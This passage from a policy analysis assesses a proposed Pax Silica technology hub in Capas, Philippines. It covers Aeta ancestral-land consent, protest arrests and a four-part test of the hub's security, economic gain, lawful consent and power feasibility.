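Money should not be the obstacle, since paying 1,000 families $50,000 each would cost $50 million, about 3% of one year's extra electricity bill at full load.

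Under Philippine rules, a project on ancestral land needs the community's free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), meaning that people decide without pressure, before work starts and knowing the facts. The government revised its consent guidelines this year, and Human Rights Watch said in August that the new version threatens Indigenous rights. A critic quoted in *Will the new FPIC guidelines fast-track the Pax Silica hub* (Eco, 2026) says that it serves corporations and that communities have lost any real chance to refuse. The BCDA says the project complies with Philippine and international law, according to SunStar's *Planned Pax Silica project heeds national, international laws*. But it conceded at the August hearing that it had not finished consulting the affected communities. The mayor of Capas, the town where the hub would be built, learned of the project from the news.

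The government's response to protests has not helped. Human Rights Watch estimated that 6,000 people demonstrated in Manila around the time of Trump's visit, and that police detained at least 245, including journalists. Smith reports that 236 of those arrested were free by 19 November, pending further investigation. The presidential palace has since invited students to submit a position paper, but they would have to write it without seeing the draft agreement.

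### Four tests for the hub

The rent-free period ends in 2028, which makes the end of that year a good time to judge the hub.

| Test | Success by the end of 2028 | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The lease names a security standard, independent testers check it, and the hub has its own power supply and meters | Tenants set their own standards, or the hub depends on the national grid operator |
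| Economic gain | A first tenant has committed to advanced packaging, with targets for Filipino engineers and suppliers | Tenants offer only simple assembly or data centres, with long tax holidays |
| Lawful consent | The government has decided the 1994 claim, an independent body has counted the families, and those who move have agreed and been paid | Clearing starts while the claim is open, or families sign waivers under pressure |
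| Feasibility | Investors have presented a plan and signed power contracts, and the BCDA has published a water study | The BCDA extends the rent-free period without a plan |

**Security** is hard to assess without the draft. The Philippines was not among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, although it hosts the alliance's first zone. Munoz points out that existing law allows the BCDA to build and own utilities, so it could install networks that meet American standards without new powers. That would be enough for a packaging plant, but a data centre holding the weights of a frontier model would need much stronger protection, and there is no sign that the BCDA is preparing for one.

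The **economic gain** could be real, because the country has the workers and experience for packaging, but it depends on terms that Manila has yet to win. The Lowy Institute recommends bargaining for technology transfer, local hiring and training, and warns that the hub could otherwise become "a glorified mineral concession with a coat of AI paint". It also mentions a corruption scandal in which auditors inspected 8,000 flood-control projects and found that 421 did not exist. The government should therefore publish who receives contracts for roads, power and relocation.

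The hub currently fails on **lawful consent**. The BCDA has no settled count of families and no dedicated money, and it has not completed its consultations. It can still correct all of this before construction, but not if it signs before consulting.

**Feasibility** depends mostly on size. A 5,000-megawatt hub is not credible on Luzon in the next few years. If power use were proportional to area, the 500-hectare first phase would need about 1,500 megawatts, or 11–12% of peak demand. A packaging plant alone would need far less. Manila should therefore sign for the first phase only, and make each later phase depend on new power and proof that the previous one delivered jobs. But a smaller site may not avoid the land dispute. The Aeta chieftain Petronila Capiz-Muñoz said in 2020 that her clan's ancestral land covered about 8,000 hectares, roughly five times the area of the whole hub, so the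 government has to decide the claim before it can know which 500 hectares it can lease.
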